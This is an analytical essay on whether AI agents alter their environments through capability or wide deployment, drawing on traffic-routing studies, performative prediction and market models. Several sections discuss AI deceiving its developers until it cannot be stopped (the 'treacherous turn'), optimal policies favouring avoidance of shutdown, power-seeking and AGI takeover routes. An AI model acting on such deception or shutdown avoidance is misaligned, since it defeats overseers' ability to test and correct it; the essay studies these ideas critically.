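# Does an AI agent change its environment because it is capable or because it is widely deployed?

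## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its developers usually train it on a model of the world, which they build from past data or write as a simulation, and then deploy it in the real world. People and other systems can react to what the agent does there, so the model may no longer match the world. Some researchers think an agent's skill is enough to cause this mismatch, while others think it depends on how widely the agent is used, which actions it can take, and how directly people and other systems respond to it. The dispute matters for safety because any proof that an agent will behave well must start from a description of the environment it will act in.

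Suppose a route-planning program has learned from past traffic that the river road usually takes 20 minutes and the ring road 25. With only one user, it sends that user along the river road, and the trip takes 20 minutes. If half the city has the program, everyone who has it and could take either road chooses the river road, which fills up, and the trip takes 35 minutes. The program is as good as it was before, but it learned from a city in which other drivers did not have its forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished in 1954 between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can change the course of events.

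Evidence for the case of the lone driver comes from a study in Seoul, *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing* (Singer, Bistritz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted recurring congestion patterns from one month of travel times on about 5,000 road segments, kept a running average for each time of the week, and planned trips over the following 13 months. On trips of half an hour or more, their planner added an average of 1.23 minutes compared with routing on live data, though it did better in about a quarter of trips.

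*Generalising Travel Time Prediction To Varying Route Choices In Urban Networks* (Gorczyca, Kucharski and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,034 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt 1,000 times, changing only their routes and keeping each vehicle's origin, destination and departure time the same. Three forecasting models that received only past traffic mispredicted total travel time by 18.7, 76 and 82.7 percent, while a model that also received the planned routes was off by 10.3 percent. The study reshuffled the routes directly, without a navigation app, and used one simulator with little variety in demand. It therefore shows only that the same trips on different routes can produce very different congestion, and that a forecaster without the routes cannot predict which congestion will result. A widely used navigation app also changes the routes people take for the same trips.

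### Footprint, and four things that may drive it

An agent's *footprint* is the change in how its surroundings behave that results from deploying it. For the route planner, it is the difference between the city's traffic with the program in use and what the traffic would have been on the same morning without it. A footprint can be welcome, for instance if the program spreads cars over idle roads. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of footprint, because an agent's effect on its surroundings can make its predictions either less or more accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that traffic forecasts tend to prove wrong because drivers move to the road with the good forecast, whereas video recommendations tend to come true because people watch what a platform shows them. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) contains a toy example of a navigation system that scores well because it has shaped the traffic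 it is judged on.

*Capability* is how well a system performs its tasks, measured with its surroundings held fixed. The Seoul test measures capability in this sense, because Singer and colleagues used recorded travel times, which their planned car could not affect. A cruder planner, which reuses the previous day's travel times, lost 2.52 minutes on the same test. That is a large difference in skill, though both planners steer one car and can only pick roads. We cannot tell from the test whether either planner would have altered Seoul's traffic, but with a single car, probably neither would have.

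*Deployment share* is the fraction of the relevant activity that a system handles, counting all its copies. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) kept the program fixed and varied its share of car trips. They simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, with services such as Google Maps and TomTom routing a share of cars that rose from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten. The services based their routes on typical traffic for the hour, so they did not adapt as adoption grew. At low adoption, the number of road segments in use rose by about 1 percent at most. It fell once adoption passed a threshold between a quarter and a half of all cars. The size of the drop depended on the city, even with the same services at the same share. At full adoption, cars used 12 to 14 percent fewer segments than with no service in Florence,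 and 4 to 7 percent fewer in Milan.

The *action space* is the set of things the agent can do. An ordinary planner can recommend a road. If the same planner, still serving one car, could also switch traffic lights to green, as some ambulances can, it would hold up everyone on the cross streets without forecasting any better. Real extensions of the action space tend to change several quantities at once. Singer and colleagues see congestion pricing as one use for their forecasts, and a toll would both widen the action space and affect every car on the road.

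*Integration* is how directly the agent's outputs act on other people and systems, and how strongly those people and systems respond. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded the trips of 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, and interviewed them. The drivers took the recommended route when they were in a hurry, but many otherwise preferred roads they knew, and they left the route when it seemed unsuited to driving or ignored local conditions. If an operator sends the same routes to a fleet of self-driving cars, as Gorczyca and colleagues envisage, the cars follow all of them. The effect on the roads therefore differs even when the agent recommends routes for the same share of trips. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, use separate parameters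 for the share of drivers who use the app and for their compliance.

Integration also includes timing. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, 2021) models drivers who act on outdated information. They switch together from one road to the other until both jam, which can be prevented if fewer drivers follow the information. In the Italian simulations, every car with a recommended route obeyed it, so Cornacchia and colleagues varied the share of cars that received recommendations while keeping compliance at its maximum.

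### The model, the policy and the guarantee

A model of the world is usually written mathematically as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the route planner, the state is the car's junction and the time of day, the action is the next road, and the reward is minus the number of minutes taken. The transition probabilities are the chances of reaching the next junction at each possible time. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

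Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) stress in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that neither the transition probabilities nor the reward depends on the policy in this set-up. The car's turn onto the river road changes the state, which the model already accounts for. A footprint appears only when the transition probabilities change, so that the same turn at the same hour leads to a later arrival because the policy is in use. P then becomes P_π, a different set of probabilities for each policy.

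Such a change is an *endogenous shift*, meaning that the deployed policy causes it. School holidays and a closed bridge also change the odds, but they would have done so without the policy. A late arrival looks the same in the data whatever its cause, so telling the causes apart requires a comparison with the same city over the same period without the policy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner get this comparison by definition. Their formalism assigns each deployed model its own data distribution, which doesn't depend on the date of deployment, and so leaves out everything else that varies over time. Cornacchia and colleagues got it by rerunning the same morning at each level of adoption, which is impossible in a real city. They also requested routes for future dates, so that no accident or strike on the day of the request could affect the results.

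The distinction affects what developers can promise. Suppose they plan a 40-minute trip and allow that any road may take up to 25 percent longer than in the model. The cities that fit this description form the *uncertainty set*, the possible environments for which the developers compute the agent's worst-case performance. In the worst of these cities, the trip takes 50 minutes. A *robustness guarantee* is a proof that performance stays above some level in every environment in the uncertainty set, which here means that the driver arrives within 50 minutes. If drivers who follow the program make every road take 40 percent longer, the trip takes 56 minutes. The proof is still correct, but it no longer covers the city. How easily that happens depends on *sensitivity*, a bound on how much the environment changes for a given change of policy. If sensitivity is zero, the environment is the same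 under every policy.

### The two claims

The strong capability claim is that a sufficiently capable agent must change its environment beyond its training model, no matter how small its share, how few its actions or how loose its integration. The deployment claim is that even a capable agent changes its environment little without share, actions and integration.

Trivedi and colleagues come closest to the capability claim. They write that the effect "varies with capability", because people have little reason to adapt when a weak system exploits a pattern in their behaviour and more reason when a stronger one does. But they don't claim that a capable system must have this effect. They expect methods that treat the world as fixed to remain effective in narrow domains, and they limit their argument to settings where other people and systems push back hard, which this report calls settings with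 high integration.

The deployment claim resembles one made in a broader debate. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change limits the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities does, and it calls the opposing view technological determinism. Narayanan and Kapoor laid the basis for this argument in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet. Both essays are about whole societies, and someone could accept both and still think that a single very capable agent would disrupt its own environment.

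The idea behind the deployment claim comes from economics. A farm that sells 100 tonnes of wheat into a market of 10 million is a *price-taker*, meaning it is too small to affect the price and can treat it as given. If the farmer becomes skilled enough to double the harvest, total supply rises by a thousandth of one percent. A producer with 40 percent of the market is a *price-setter*, whose own choices move the price. It can remove a tenth of all the wheat on sale by holding back a quarter of its harvest, which requires no skill at farming. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw the same distinction between a firm that can only adjust its predictions to current conditions and a firm that can gain by changing those conditions.

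The two claims conflict when a very capable agent is narrowly deployed. Both could also be false as stated. If footprint grew as capability multiplied by share, enough capability could make up for any share, however small, and a small enough share could offset any given level of capability. The question would then be which combinations of capability and share occur in practice.

Capability can also increase an agent's footprint indirectly, because a better planner attracts more users. The footprint then grows through share and would stop growing if share were held fixed, so the effect counts in favor of the deployment claim as defined here. A defender of the capability claim can fairly answer that nobody holds share fixed outside an experiment.

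### Influence an agent could have and influence it exerts

A system's footprint is the influence it actually exerts. *Performative power* measures a firm's potential influence, defined as the largest average change in a population that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. For example, a navigation app might be used by half the drivers in a city but send each of them along the road they would have taken anyway. Its footprint would be close to zero, even though its owner could fill any street in the city with traffic tomorrow by changing a few lines of code. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that their measure can also be applied in retrospect, to the effect of something a firm has already done.

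An observed footprint proves that the agent had at least that much influence available. The absence of a footprint is much weaker evidence that it had none, since the agent may have had no occasion to use its influence, or its developers may have held it back. The strong capability claim is about exerted influence, because it holds that a capable agent must change its environment. A lack of observed change therefore counts more heavily against it than against the milder claim that a capable agent could change its surroundings if it pursued different ends.

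### What would count as evidence

To test the strong capability claim, researchers would keep the agent's share, action space and integration small and fixed while raising its capability. In traffic, they would give one car better and better planners. The claim would gain support if other drivers' travel times drifted away from the model's predictions as the planner improved, with no outside cause. A highly capable agent in a narrow deployment would count against the claim if its surroundings still behaved as the model predicts. One clear case should refute a claim about what "must" happen, but a defender can always reply that the agent was not capable enough. No observation can refute the claim unless it includes a capability threshold fixed in advance.

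For the deployment claim to hold, footprint has to grow when share, actions or integration grow at constant capability, and it has to stay small when capability alone grows. Cornacchia and colleagues found evidence that share matters in routing. They did not vary a service's skill independently of everything else, so their results cannot settle whether a better service with the same following would have changed traffic more. A small agent with few permitted actions and weak connections that still transformed its surroundings would count against the deployment claim, as would two agents with equal share, actions and integration whose footprints differed widely because one was more skilled.

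Internet companies come close to testing the effect of share when they try a new recommendation algorithm on a small fraction of their users. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains why the results can differ systematically from those of a full rollout. Users, items and creators interact across the groups with the old and new algorithms, so the new algorithm is tested in an environment largely shaped by the old one. This often makes it look worse than it would at full scale. The gap would not exist if the environment did not depend on share. So if a trial on 2 percent of users shows no change in their surroundings, a rollout to 50 percent could still change them.

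## The argument that capability itself changes the environment

Trivedi and colleagues make the fullest recent case for the capability view in a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They use "solipsistic superintelligence" to mean an extremely capable task solver that its developers trained as if nobody would react to it. The paper opens with a scenario set in San Francisco in 2027. Three rival booking agents have learned to reserve tables that nobody will use, so that their own customers are sure of a seat. The restaurants' software responds by overbooking, and pricing programs count the unused bookings as real demand. On a Friday evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, although each agent did what its developers asked.

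### Three definitions

*Endogenous non-stationarity* is Trivedi and colleagues' term for an endogenous shift that comes about through other actors. A learning problem has this property if deploying the policy π makes

P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a) or R_π(s, a) ≠ R(s, a),

where R is the reward, and if the change happens because people, institutions or other programs adapt to π. The second condition makes the term narrower than "endogenous shift". If an operator sends a thousand of its own cars down the river road, they slow each other down before any other driver has reacted. The definition therefore leaves out the plainest effect of a large deployment share.

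The *train-test-deploy gap* is the performance that a policy loses when it moves from the historical world to the one that has responded to it:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π).

J is the expected sum of discounted rewards, computed under P for J_train and under P_π for J_deploy. The route planner's reward is minus the number of minutes a trip takes, so if a trip took 20 minutes in the training data and 35 in the city, the gap is −20 − (−35) = 15 minutes.

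The third definition concerns what further training does. Let θ stand for the adjustable settings of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient ∇J_train points in the direction in which a small change to θ raises the training score fastest. The policy is *self-undermining* at θ if

∇J_train(π_θ) · ∇J_deploy(π_θ) < 0,

which means that a small step in that direction makes the deployed agent perform worse. A large gap does not imply this. The planner with the 15-minute gap may still get better in the real city with every round of training, just from a worse starting point.

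### The proof, term by term

Proposition A.4 in the paper's appendix gives sufficient conditions for a policy to be self-undermining. The proof splits the effect of a change in θ on deployed performance into two parts with the chain rule:

dJ_deploy/dθ = ∂J_deploy/∂θ (others' policies held fixed) + Σ_j (∂J_deploy/∂π_j) · (dπ_j^BR/dθ).

Suppose θ is the number of spare tables a booking agent holds for each customer. The first term is the direct gain, which is the effect of changing θ while everyone else behaves as before. Suppose one more spare table per customer means that 6 more of every 100 customers are seated.

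The second term adds up the effects of the other actors' adaptation. For each other actor j, dπ_j^BR/dθ is how far that actor's best response moves when the agent changes its policy, and ∂J_deploy/∂π_j is how much that movement raises or lowers the agent's score. Suppose the restaurants respond to the additional no-shows by overbooking 4 percent more, and each percent of overbooking leaves 2 more customers in a hundred without a seat. The second term is then −8 and the total is −2. In the training data, where the restaurants never react, the same change scores +6, so training moves the agent towards a policy that seats fewer of its customers.

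The proposition assumes that other actors best-respond to the agent's policy, that their responses vary smoothly with it and harm the agent, and that the direct gain is positive whenever the training score improves. Under these assumptions, the loss outweighs the gain once the response is strong enough. Trivedi and colleagues add this strength as a further condition, requiring "sufficiently aggressive exploitation", which they measure by the size of the response, ‖dπ^BR/dθ‖.

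The mathematics is sound, but it does not include capability as a variable. The paper links capability to a strong response only in its prose, where it argues that a stronger system gives others more reason to adapt and so causes sharper changes of regime. This is plausible for a given agent in a given market. However, a restaurant's reason to adapt depends on its total losses, which are the loss per booking times the number of bookings.

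Suppose the booking agent handles 1 percent of reservations instead of all of them, and restaurants respond in proportion to the no-shows they see. They overbook by 0.04 percent more, the agent loses 0.08 customers in a hundred, and the total is +5.92. Even if a more skilful version provoked three times the response per booking, the loss would be only 0.24. If the agent again handles the whole market and better timing doubles the direct gain to 12, with the same response from restaurants, the total is 12 − 8 = +4, so the extra skill removes the self-undermining property. Capability creates that property only if it increases the loss from the response by a larger factor than it increases the gain, and none of the four assumptions implies that it does.

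Even a small actor can sometimes provoke a response. A casino will bar a single skilled card counter who places a tiny fraction of its bets, but it will keep serving a bad one. The two players have the same share of bets and the same permitted moves and differ only in skill, so the casino is reacting to capability. It can do so because integration is high, meaning that it watches each player and can single one out. A restaurant that traced its no-shows to one agent could likewise refuse that agent's bookings, but a restaurant that sees only its overall no-show rate would never notice the agent.

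The smoothness assumption also fits badly with the rest of the paper. Trivedi and colleagues stress that situations with many adapting actors usually have several equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour), and that a deployment can tip a society from a good equilibrium into a bad one. At such a tipping point the best response jumps and has no derivative, so the proposition does not cover the sharp changes of regime that they expect from very capable systems.

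Even where the proof applies, it concerns the agent's performance, not how much the agent changes its environment. The barred card counter loses all future winnings, but the casino runs much as it did before. A video platform whose recommendations change what millions of people watch has a large effect on its environment, but its predictions improve as a result. That violates the assumption that adaptation harms the agent, so the proposition would not cover the platform.

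The paper's appendix cites systems already in use as evidence that people and institutions adapt. Habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and writers with a spell-checker pay less attention to spelling. Companies that help websites rank higher rework their methods each time a search engine changes its algorithm. But nearly all of these systems have enormous numbers of users, and a spell-checker is hardly a capable agent, so the cases fit the deployment claim at least as well as the capability claim.

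The paper's concession that methods built for a fixed world can keep working in narrow domains also suggests that capability alone is not enough to change the environment. If it were, those methods would fail in narrow domains too.

### Whether a capable agent could foresee the response

An agent that is good at prediction might predict how its environment will react to it. The booking agent would work out that holding one more spare table per customer leads to a total of −2, and would hold fewer. Trivedi and colleagues state this objection fairly. On this view, moving from P to P_π only makes the prediction problem larger, and continued scaling will solve it as it solved image recognition and protein folding.

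They reply, first, that the necessary data do not exist, because nobody has observed how people behave once this particular system operates at scale among people who know about it. Second, people react to forecasts about their own behaviour. They point to financial markets, where decades of modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, and to epidemics, which change course when people hear the forecast and stay at home. Third, the agent has to model restaurants that are modelling the agent, and so on without end. Any real computation must stop somewhere, and at that point it treats the restaurants as fixed again.

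A proof by Grunberg and Modigliani weakens the second reply. Their 1954 work, which distinguished private from public predictions, also proved that a public prediction can be correct if the outcome varies continuously with it within a bounded range. Suppose a forecast of f minutes for the river road leads to an actual time of 50 − f, because a shorter forecast attracts more drivers. A forecast of 20 minutes then produces a trip of 30, but a forecast of 25 comes true. Finding that number requires some knowledge of how drivers react, but the feedback does not make it impossible. The endless regress also matters less when a rough answer is enough. The booking agent, for example, can decide to stop from the sign of the total alone.

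The lack of data is a more serious obstacle, but it arises from scale. Developers can release an agent to a few hundred people, watch how they respond, and retrain it. But if a response begins only when half the city has the agent, developers cannot observe it and retrain the agent beforehand. So the best reply to the foresight objection depends on a large share of people having the agent.

Trivedi and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models retaliated without forgiveness in repeated games and failed to coordinate. They argue that if scale were the remedy, such failures should shrink as models improve. Those experiments cannot show how the trend continues in later models, and a model may play badly simply because it has had little training in such games.

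They also reply that even a perfect forecaster would have no right to steer a society by its forecasts, because people in an open society must be able to contest the decisions that affect them. This is a reason to object to what such an agent might do, but it does not show how much the agent would change its environment.

If an agent could foresee its effects on the environment, its model would account for them, but the effects would not necessarily be smaller. A booking agent that anticipates how restaurants will react may hold fewer tables, or it may hold exactly as many as it takes to push the restaurants into a policy that suits it. In the second case, the agent changes the restaurants' policy, but its model included that change. This would be a counterexample to the strong capability claim that a sufficiently capable agent must change its environment in ways its training model does not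 include.

### Good behaviour that does not carry over

An older argument starts from the agent's options instead of other people's reactions. *Context disaster*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, compares testing an AI to drawing balls from a barrel. Repeated draws support statistical conclusions about later draws from the same barrel, but running a system that is stronger or less confined than the one tested is like drawing from a different barrel.

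The entry states this semi-formally. Let U be the goal that the AI pursues and V what its developers really value, with V set to zero for the outcome in which they never run the AI. At first the AI can choose only from a narrow set of policies Π₁, and the policy in Π₁ with the highest U also has a positive V. Later it can choose from a wider set Π₂, and the policy with the highest U now has a negative V. For example, an AI whose goal is to make people smile can at first do so only by doing its work well. Once it understands people better, it realises that it could achieve the same goal by giving them heroin.

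Arbital describes a second route to the same failure, the *treacherous turn*. An AI may recognise that U differs from V and expect its programmers to edit its goals if they notice the difference. It then behaves as they wish until they can no longer stop it. More behavioural testing would not help, since an honest system and a deceptive one would pass the same tests.

Neither route requires the environment to have changed before the AI misbehaves. Heroin would have had the same effect on people on the first day, so the transition probabilities may be unchanged. But the AI enters states its developers never tested, where their model may be wrong only because they lack data. This can be just as dangerous as an endogenous shift, but the diagnosis is different.

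Greater capability is also only one source of new options in this argument. According to Arbital, new options typically come from greater intelligence, but they may come from new material means or release from a confined setting. For example, a developer who gives an unchanged program control of traffic lights widens its options without making it smarter. Intelligence matters because Π contains only the policies that the AI can understand and invent, so greater intelligence can expand Π even when the list of permitted actions stays the same.

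### The theorem that optimal policies keep options open

If many different goals favoured acquiring control, a capable agent might disturb its surroundings whatever its developers had asked of it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put a version of this idea into mathematical form. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

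POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor and V*_R(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s under the reward function R. The expectation averages over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down must stay in one state forever, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

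The main results compare two actions available in the same state. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns every possible future after the first action into a possible future after the second. The second action then offers at least as many options, and Turner and colleagues prove that it is optimal for at least as many reward functions, counting every way of shuffling rewards among states. A related theorem, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, compares only the states or cycles in which the agent can end up. It implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions when several other lasting states are available.

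*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and survival leads to the highest value in four.

The theorems of 2019 assume an agent that always acts optimally and observes the state completely, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Given two actions, the options after one must contain a relabelled copy of the options after the other, and the agent must not be able to reach those options by a third action. The theorems also assume that the transition probabilities are the same under every policy. This sets sensitivity to zero, so they cannot show that an agent changes how its environment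 behaves. They show which options optimal agents tend to favour in a fixed environment. A planner that can only choose roads, for example, might harmlessly favour junctions with several exits.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with a long horizon would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. To conclude from their theorem that an agent will change its environment, one must also assume that the agent can try to seize resources there and that it will succeed.

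Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the method of counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states which the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Accepting this result would mean that there is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, but this gives up the reason for thinking that shutdown is unattractive, which was that it counts as only one state.

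Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, it is not mere luck that the two values aren't swapped. A longer list of possible crimes also doesn't make that person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that it may be hard to specify one that avoids harmful power-seeking. The difficulty depends on the training method, which the theorem does not model.

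### A modern human in the Stone Age

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) considers two ways in which misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) might gain control of the world. A single system might do so through technological breakthroughs, or several might gradually acquire influence. He offers an analogy against the idea that superior intelligence would be enough for the first: a modern human sent back to the Stone Age could not take it over alone. The traveller would know about metal, engines and germs, but would have no tools and nobody to give orders to.

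The time-traveller analogy is imperfect. Capability means performance at tasks with the surroundings held fixed, and most modern people would perform badly at tracking deer or making flint blades. The traveller has more knowledge than the people of the time but no better a brain, so the comparison is weak evidence about an agent that would learn every local skill faster than anyone alive. Taking over is also much harder than changing the environment. A traveller who taught one band of hunters to make better bows might change hunting across a whole region without ruling anybody.

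The bows would spread because other people copied them, which suggests the first reply to Ngo. A more capable agent attracts more users, and its effect on its environment grows with its share of the market. In a standard economic model, the firm with lower costs takes the larger share. On this view, asking what a brilliant agent would do with one user is artificial, because it would not have only one user for long.

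This is a persuasive account of what usually happens, but it depends on customers being able to judge quality, no contracts or rules tying them to a rival, and the developer choosing to sell. A developer can instead keep its best system for internal use. Ngo himself lists constrained deployment among the factors that decide whether misaligned AGIs gain control, and such constraints would matter little if capability settled the outcome.

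The second reply is that a more capable agent can reach more outcomes with the same actions. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Every algorithm that plays it has the same five actions (up, down, left, right and jump). DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, does not learn to leave the first room, so changing its rewards cannot make it fetch a sword from another one. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much better, can reach many more rooms and return to them. Designers can therefore direct it to far more outcomes.

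The 2022 results follow from this *retargetability*, which means that changing the agent's settings redirects it from one outcome to another. The agent doesn't have to be optimal. Even a procedure that picks a final outcome at random will usually leave the first room, because far more outcomes lie outside it. But the procedure must be able to carry out its choice. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a random destination, which takes skill.

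If the action space means every outcome an agent can bring about, then capability enlarges it by definition, and nobody could raise one while holding the other fixed. It is more useful to define the action space as what the developers permit the agent to use, such as buttons, tools or roads. By that definition, DQN and Go-Explore have the same action space but differ greatly in how much of the game they can reach, so part of the influence that a deployment view would attribute to actions comes from skill. However, the game doesn't settle whether reaching more of an environment means changing it more, because its traps and ladders work the same way however well the agent plays.

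The third reply is that a capable agent is better at finding actions with large effects. Suppose a planner controls a single car and may choose where it stops as well as which road it takes. At rush hour, the car could block the only bridge over the river and hold up half the city. A poor planner might do this by accident, but a good one with a reason to delay traffic would find the bridge at once. Both planners have the same tiny share of traffic and the same permitted actions, so their different effects on the city come from their skill and goals. A few researchers using an AI system could likewise make discoveries that have large effects.

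This is the best reply to Ngo because it does not require capability to lead to wide deployment first. It does require that a single agent have some way to affect many others. One car can have that much influence by stopping on the bridge because thousands of other trips depend on the bridge and the car is allowed to stop there. A planner that could only choose the next road could not close the bridge, however well it understood the traffic.

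## The argument that market position decides

Economists' standard account of why some sellers set prices and others accept them starts from a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In the model, several firms sell the same good, and the price falls as their total sales rise. Each firm chooses the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others sell.

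### How market share moves a price

Let q be one firm's output, Q the output of all firms together, P(Q) the price at which buyers take all of it, and c the firm's cost of making one more unit. An extra unit earns the firm P, but it also lowers the price of every unit the firm was already selling. At the most profitable quantity, the extra income equals the extra cost:

P + q · P′(Q) = c.

P′(Q) is the change in price per extra unit sold, and it is negative. Rearranging gives

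(P − c)/P = s/ε.

Here s = q/Q is the firm's market share, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The left side is the markup, the fraction of the price that exceeds the firm's cost. A firm's markup equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand. This ratio also measures the firm's influence, because it is the percentage by which the price falls if the firm raises its output by 1 percent while the others keep theirs unchanged.

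Suppose two firms sell into a market where the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs them 40 to make. Each sells 20, and the price is 60. The markup is a third of the price, which equals each firm's market share of one half divided by the demand elasticity of 1.5. Then the first firm finds a better production method and cuts its unit cost to 10. It now sells 40, its rival cuts its sales to 10, and the price falls to 50. But if the first firm's workshop is so small that it can never sell more than 1 unit, the price is 69.5 whether its unit cost is 40 or 10.

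| First firm's cost | Limit on its output | First firm sells | Rival sells | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (not in the market) | – | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 40 | none | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | none | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 40 | 1 unit | 1 | 29.5 | 69.5 |
| 10 | 1 unit | 1 | 29.5 | 69.5 |

The first firm's footprint is the difference between the price with it in the market and the price without it, which is 70. Better production doubles the footprint from 10 to 20 for the firm that can expand. The workshop's footprint is 0.5 at either production cost. Better production still makes the workshop richer, since its markup rises from 42 to 86 percent of the price. The markup formula does not apply to the workshop, because its size fixes its output and it would sell more if it could. A 1 percent change in its output would move the price by about 0.014 percent.

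Even if the first firm could sell up to 20 units, the fall in its cost would leave the price at exactly 60. In Cournot's model, the price depends only on total output, so skill can affect it only by changing how much a firm sells. This follows from the model's assumption that each firm decides only how much to sell. The example clarifies what the deployment claim means, but it is not evidence that real agents can affect their surroundings in only one way.

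The result also depends on how firms compete. In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected that firms set prices, not quantities. If the two firms with a cost of 40 sell identical goods and buyers always choose the cheaper one, each undercuts the other until both charge 40. Each then has half the market and no markup. If one firm's cost falls to 10, it can charge just under 40 and take every customer. Its share doubles and the price hardly moves, but the firm can now choose any price between 10 and 40 without losing money or customers, because its cost is lower than its rival's.

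In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) draw on this old disagreement to warn against measuring a digital platform's power by its market share. They argue that share is a good proxy when customers are slow to leave, which is hard to assume where anyone can open an account elsewhere for free. Many people with accounts also barely use them.

### The largest change a firm could cause

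The idea that influence depends on position appeared in forecasting before it appeared in computing. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority and reach would change the economy it described. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he also saw that a monopoly forecaster would have a stronger effect than one of several competing forecasters. Deployment share roughly measures reach, but authority may come from either position or capability, since people may believe a forecaster because of an official title or because the earlier forecasts were good.

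Performative power makes the idea exact. Hardt and colleagues define it as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the population, and z(u) is the data that describe person u under the firm's current algorithm. F is the set of changes the firm could make, and z_f(u) is the data that would describe the same person after change f. dist measures how far apart z(u) and z_f(u) are, E averages over chance, and the sum divided by |U| averages over people. The supremum, sup, gives the largest average effect of any change in F.

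Suppose 300 of a city's 1,000 drivers use a navigation app, and let z be the number of minutes a driver spends on the river road each week. Suppose also that the most disruptive update the app's owner could release would change z by 20 minutes for each user and by 2 minutes for each of the other drivers, because the road would become emptier or fuller. Performative power is then (300 × 20 + 700 × 2)/1,000 = 7.4 minutes. If the app had 30 users and a tenth of the effect on each of the other drivers, performative power would be about 0.8 minutes.

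The measure of performative power depends on what the investigator chooses to include. Enlarging F, the set of changes available to the firm, can raise it but not lower it. A video platform may have a lot of power over what viewers watch and little over what creators film, because these are different populations with different data. But Hardt and colleagues point out that the investigator does not need to know the firm's goal or how good the firm is at achieving it. A clumsy firm and a skilful one have the same performative power if they have the same users and available changes, and people would respond to them in the same way.

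This makes the measure useful for regulators but hard to use as evidence in this dispute. It leaves out how skillfully a firm chooses among its options, so it cannot be used to determine whether that skill matters to the influence the firm actually exerts. Skill can still affect the measure through its inputs. A better engineering team can build algorithms that a worse one cannot, which enlarges F if the investigator counts only what the firm is able to build. People may also follow good recommendations more readily than bad ones.

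Performative power also differs from market share. A single car that can stop on the only bridge has a negligible share of traffic but considerable performative power. However, because performative power is an average, it can hide large effects on a few people. An algorithm that ruins ten people in a city of a million has performative power close to zero.

### Learning from data and steering people

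A firm can reduce its prediction errors in two ways. It can learn, by fitting its model more closely to the data it has, or it can steer, by deploying a model that makes people's behaviour easier to predict. For example, a video platform could reward creators for making each video much like the last, so that their audiences behave more predictably.

Hardt and colleagues put a limit on what steering can add. Let PR(θ) be the average error of model θ once people have responded to it. Let θ_SL be the model that fits the existing data best, and θ_PO the model with the lowest error after deployment. Then

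PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where P is performative power and L is the most that the error can change when a data point moves by one unit.

The factor of 4 comes from adding two changes in error, each at most 2LP. Any model the firm could deploy moves people by at most P, on average, from where they are today. The populations that result from any two models are therefore at most 2P apart, and a given model's error differs by at most 2LP between them. So after deployment the learned model can do at most 2LP worse than it did on the old data, and the steering model can do at most 2LP better. The learned model did at least as well as the steering model on the old data, so it ends up at most 4LP behind.

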